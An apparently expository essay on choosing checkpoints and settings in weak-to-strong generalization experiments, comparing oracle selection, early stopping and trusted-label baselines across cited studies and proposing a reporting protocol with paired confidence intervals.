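"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. The choice needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. By the same argument, a weak-to-strong loss function whose students peak early and then decline is incomplete without a rule for when to stop training.

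Their experiments show how much the rule can matter. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets. The baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error over all training images. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains the network to use features that relate to the answer in the same way in every domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, average accuracy | IRM, average accuracy | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
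|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Validation images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM scores below the baseline under the permissible selection rule but above it under oracle selection. This reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. A model that ignores colour does better on the test domain but scores worse on validation images where colour still helps. Similarly, a better student can score worse against the weak labels used for early stopping.

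No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point when every algorithm used the same selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached the same conclusion in the conference version, which compared fourteen algorithms.

### Only as a labelled upper bound

Banning oracle selection completely would also remove useful information. If a student finishes with a PGR of 0.5, researchers can't tell from that score alone whether an earlier checkpoint was better. With an oracle score they can, which helps them decide whether to work on stopping rules or on the training itself.

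Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for this purpose, arguing that an incomplete algorithm can still be a step towards a complete one. They ask researchers to label such results, to avoid comparing them with results from methods that don't use an oracle, and to limit access to the test domain, because a researcher with unlimited access could train on it.

Their own limit was 20 evaluations per algorithm, one for each combination of settings. They also ruled out oracle early stopping by training every model for a fixed number of steps and evaluating only its final checkpoint. The oracle's average advantage of about two points therefore comes entirely from choosing settings. Its score is not strictly an upper bound, because a search beyond 20 evaluations might have found better settings.

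Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, propose further restricting the oracle by making it choose one combination of settings for several test domains at once. They measured leakage as the oracle's score minus the score under ordinary validation. Using three test domains instead of one reduced leakage by 35% to 79% across four groups of domains. In the group with the most leakage, it fell from 1.26 points to 0.72.

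Researchers could apply the same idea to weak-to-strong experiments by choosing one training length for all datasets and model pairs, instead of the best checkpoint in each run. The result would still depend on ground truth, but there would be far fewer opportunities for lucky checkpoints to inflate it.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) gives several oracle scores for the same self-training runs. Lin trained language models on their own solutions to programming problems, rewarding each solution that passed an automatic grader. Training consisted of ten campaigns of 20 steps, and each campaign started where the previous one ended. Within a campaign, the success rate often rose and then fell. The table gives averages over five runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

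| Choice of checkpoint | Scores available to the rule | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final | None | 11.8% |
| Simulated early stopping, after three successive declines from the peak | Past steps only | 34.2% |
| Best in hindsight | The whole run | 37.8% |

Early stopping here uses only the scores up to the stopping point, while choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight also uses later scores. The best checkpoint scores 26 points higher than the final one. Early stopping gains 22.4 of those points, which requires accurate scores but not later ones, and the other 3.6 require hindsight.

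Lin's stopping rule uses the true grader at every step, so it would count as an oracle in a weak-to-strong experiment. The rule is reasonable for code, because a programmer who owns the tests may use them during training. In an ordinary weak-to-strong run, the supervisor can save every checkpoint and choose one after training ends, so the need for hindsight is not an obstacle.

Lin describes the simulated score as achievable, but real runs with a related rule averaged only 22.2% over three seeds. That rule based each campaign's length on the step at which the previous one had peaked, and passed the best checkpoint on to the next campaign. Because the two rules differ, moving from simulation to practice does not explain the whole shortfall. Selection bias also inflates the simulated score.

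Choosing the best checkpoint at each stage doesn't guarantee a better result when later training builds on that choice. In a shorter comparison with three campaigns, Lin's best-checkpoint oracle ended at 0.4% on Python problems, against 24.2% for ordinary training. Oracle selection gives an upper bound only for the saved checkpoints of a finished run, not for what other choices might have produced.

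### When a supervisor can afford some trusted labels

A company might obtain a little ground truth by paying experts to spend several days on each of a hundred questions. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) models this in a weak-to-strong experiment by assigning a price to each kind of label. In one comparison, a weak label costs a tenth as much as a high-quality one, so the price of 100 high-quality labels would buy 1,000 weak ones.

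*Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for obtaining some ground-truth labels. Weak labels can differ from the truth in any way, so a model that learns from them alone can have unbounded error. The paper therefore assumes a small set of clean validation labels for early stopping and tuning, as is standard in its field. Such labels could also distinguish the two cases described earlier, where the weak labels are identical but longer training helps in one and does harm in the other.

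A small set of trusted labels gives only rough guidance, however. Suppose the best checkpoint is right 72% of the time and the final one 70%, and they disagree on 10% of questions. With 100 labels, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the better checkpoint scores higher only about three-quarters of the time. Picking it 95% of the time would require roughly 670 labels.

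The main objection to using ground truth to choose a checkpoint is that anyone who has trusted labels can train on them. Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), which studies *weakly supervised learning*, a neighbouring field where the weak labels come from sources such as keyword rules instead of a smaller model. Many methods in that field appeared to need only weak labels for training, but they used clean validation labels to choose settings and decide when to stop.

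Zhu and colleagues compared five such methods on eight English datasets, whose validation sets held between 178 and 12,000 examples. All the methods used RoBERTa-base, a fairly small pretrained language model. Every method was more accurate than the weak labels when the validation labels were clean. When the validation labels were weak, the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

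They then gave the same number of clean labels to two rivals. COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, used them for validation. The other approach ignored the weak labels and fine-tuned directly on the clean ones, for 6,000 steps with fixed settings, so it needed no labels for stopping. COSINE was better with fewer than five labels per class, but direct training soon overtook it:

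| Task | Clean labels at which direct training caught up |
|---|---|
| Text classification | About 10 per class on three of four datasets |
| Classifying relations between things named in a text | 10 to 20 per class |
| Finding names in text, CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences |
| Finding names in text, OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

Even the 400 sentences were only about 0.3% of the number that COSINE used with weak labels.

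Zhu and colleagues did better still by simply fine-tuning on the weak labels and then continuing on the clean ones. This matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even when those were also followed by fine-tuning on the clean labels. But with 50 clean labels per class, or 500 clean sentences for the task of finding names, starting from weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

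In weak-to-strong training, students beat their supervisors without clean validation labels in both the original experiments and EleutherAI's replication, so the failure of weak validation labels does not carry over directly. Pretraining may explain part of the difference. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words learned the weak labels' errors faster than the true answers. The ordinary version, pretrained on 100 billion words, at first agreed more with the true labels than with the weak ones, and later shifted towards the weak ones.

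### Weak labels looked stronger on harder tasks

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results on the old datasets but argued that those datasets were too easy. Many had few, evenly balanced classes and needed no specialist knowledge. Their own benchmark includes 77 kinds of banking query and several kinds of unfair contract term. They measured the *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches the better of two approaches that also use weak labels.

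The crossover came before 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but after 1,000 on the banking queries and a set of product reviews with 31 categories. When Zhang and colleagues improved the labelling rules for a dataset of chemical relations, the crossover rose from about 800 labels to 1,600, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections.

The table compares training on clean labels alone with training on weak labels first. The scores are accuracies, except for contract terms, where they are F1 on a 0-to-100 scale.

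| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Weak labels, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical relations | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Chemical relations | 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 1,016 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Unfair contract terms | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, close to the threshold that Zhu and colleagues found. The result on contract terms is a clearer exception, since weak labels still helped a great deal when all 200 clean labels were used.

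Zhang and colleagues make a good case for weak labels, but not for using clean labels only to choose a checkpoint. Their successful method uses the clean labels to decide when to stop the first stage of training, then trains on them in the second. Neither paper used a smaller language model as the supervisor, so the crossover points could be quite different in weak-to-strong training.

### Equal use of the same labels

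A weak-to-strong method that uses n trusted labels to choose a checkpoint should be compared with baselines trained on the same n labels. One baseline is the strong model trained on those labels alone. Another is the student trained on weak labels and then on the n trusted ones for a fixed number of steps. If neither baseline does better than the method, choosing a checkpoint was a sensible use of the labels.

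Large models require a third comparison, which is to put a few trusted examples in the prompt. Burns and colleagues tested seven language tasks and found that, on many of them, prompting the largest models with five correct examples became competitive with full ground-truth fine-tuning. The same five labels could hardly distinguish two similar checkpoints if used to choose between them.

Choosing a checkpoint also uses very little of the information in the labels. Picking one of 20 checkpoints uses at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, while 100 balanced yes-or-no labels contain up to 100 bits. Training on the labels can use much more of that information, but a model trained on very few labels can also learn the wrong thing from them. This may be why COSINE did better with fewer than five labels per class.

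The value of trusted labels depends on how often they contradict the weak ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of the second training stage was greatest when about 50% of the trusted labels matched the weak labels, and dropped substantially once more than 70% did. If a weak supervisor is right 90% of the time, about 90% of randomly chosen trusted labels will match its labels, so training may require many more trusted labels or a way to find the supervisor's likely mistakes.

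A supervisor also has a reason not to train on every trusted label. EleutherAI argues that even if a student happens to generalise well, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Labels already used to train the student or choose its checkpoint cannot give an unbiased check. A supervisor with 300 trusted labels might train on 200 and keep 100 for a final test, although if the student is right 70% of the time, the test's standard error would be nearly 5 percentage points.

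Experts will also find some questions easier to check than others. If the trusted labels cover only the easier questions, experimenters may choose a checkpoint that still copies the supervisor on the hard ones. Giving each method the same number of labels does not solve this, so experimenters should also report how they picked the questions.

### A reporting protocol

An experimenter can satisfy all three positions by reporting a permissible score as the main result and the oracle score as a diagnostic, and by counting any trusted labels among the resources the method uses. The next example uses the invented student that peaked at 72% again, now with 2,000 yes-or-no test questions.

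| | Supervisor | Student, final | Student, weak-label stopping | Student, oracle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| PGR | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 95% interval for PGR | | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.68 | |
| Supervisor's errors repeated | 100% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 35% |

The paper would give the procedure alongside the scores:

| Item | Example entry | Error it prevents |
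|---|---|---|
| Main result | Weak-label stopping, fixed before testing | Picking whichever rule scored best |
| Supervisor's checkpoint | Best of 20 on 1,000 correct validation labels | Beating a supervisor that was merely badly trained |
| Ceiling's checkpoint | Same rule, and as many settings tried as for the student | Raising PGR with a low ceiling |
| Data for the oracle's choice | 1,000 labelled questions, none in the test set | Mistaking luck on the test for a better model |
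| Trusted labels given to the student | None for the main result | Hiding a cost, or omitting the matched comparison |
| Ground-truth evaluations of students | 20 checkpoints on the selection set, 3 on the test set, 60 during development on other datasets | Presenting the end of a long search as a first attempt |

Showing the three student scores side by side keeps readers from mistaking the oracle's 0.60 for a score a supervisor could have achieved. It also shows how much of the gap weak-label stopping closes and how much still needs ground truth.

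The share of the supervisor's errors that each student repeats helps to explain the gains. Weak-label stopping adds a point of accuracy over the final checkpoint, but the students from both checkpoints repeat 70% of the errors. The gain must therefore come from keeping more of the supervisor's correct answers, perhaps because the student had memorised less. The oracle's student repeats only 60% of the errors. Without the row for repeated errors, a reader might attribute both gains to less imitation. The ceiling model shares 35% of the supervisor's errors without copying them, so 35% is the baseline.

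The intervals for PGR should be *paired*, because all the models answer the same questions. To calculate one, the experimenter resamples the test questions with replacement, keeps the models' answers to each question together, recomputes PGR, and repeats this many times. In the example, treating the three accuracies as independent would widen the final student's interval from 0.43–0.57 to 0.38–0.62.

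The oracle gap needs its own paired confidence interval. Suppose the oracle's student and the weak-label student differ in correctness on 8% of the questions, and the gap between them is 0.05, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.11. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment would not establish that oracle selection gave a better model, even though that model's score is higher.

These intervals account only for the choice of test questions. Training varies too, so the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, with several seeds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated theirs three times. In Lin's results, a method for managing the campaigns appeared to beat ordinary training by 14.1 points on the 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds, but by only about 2 points with five.

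Pairing by seed can also reveal an effect that separate intervals hide. On Lin's 3-billion-parameter model, the same method averaged 9.5% and ordinary training 4.9%, with overlapping intervals. The interval for the within-seed difference ran from 0.4 to 8.9 points, which excludes zero.

The count of evaluations has to include those run during development. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can use test data to narrow the range of settings before the official search starts. That range then favours the test set, even if each later choice follows the rules.
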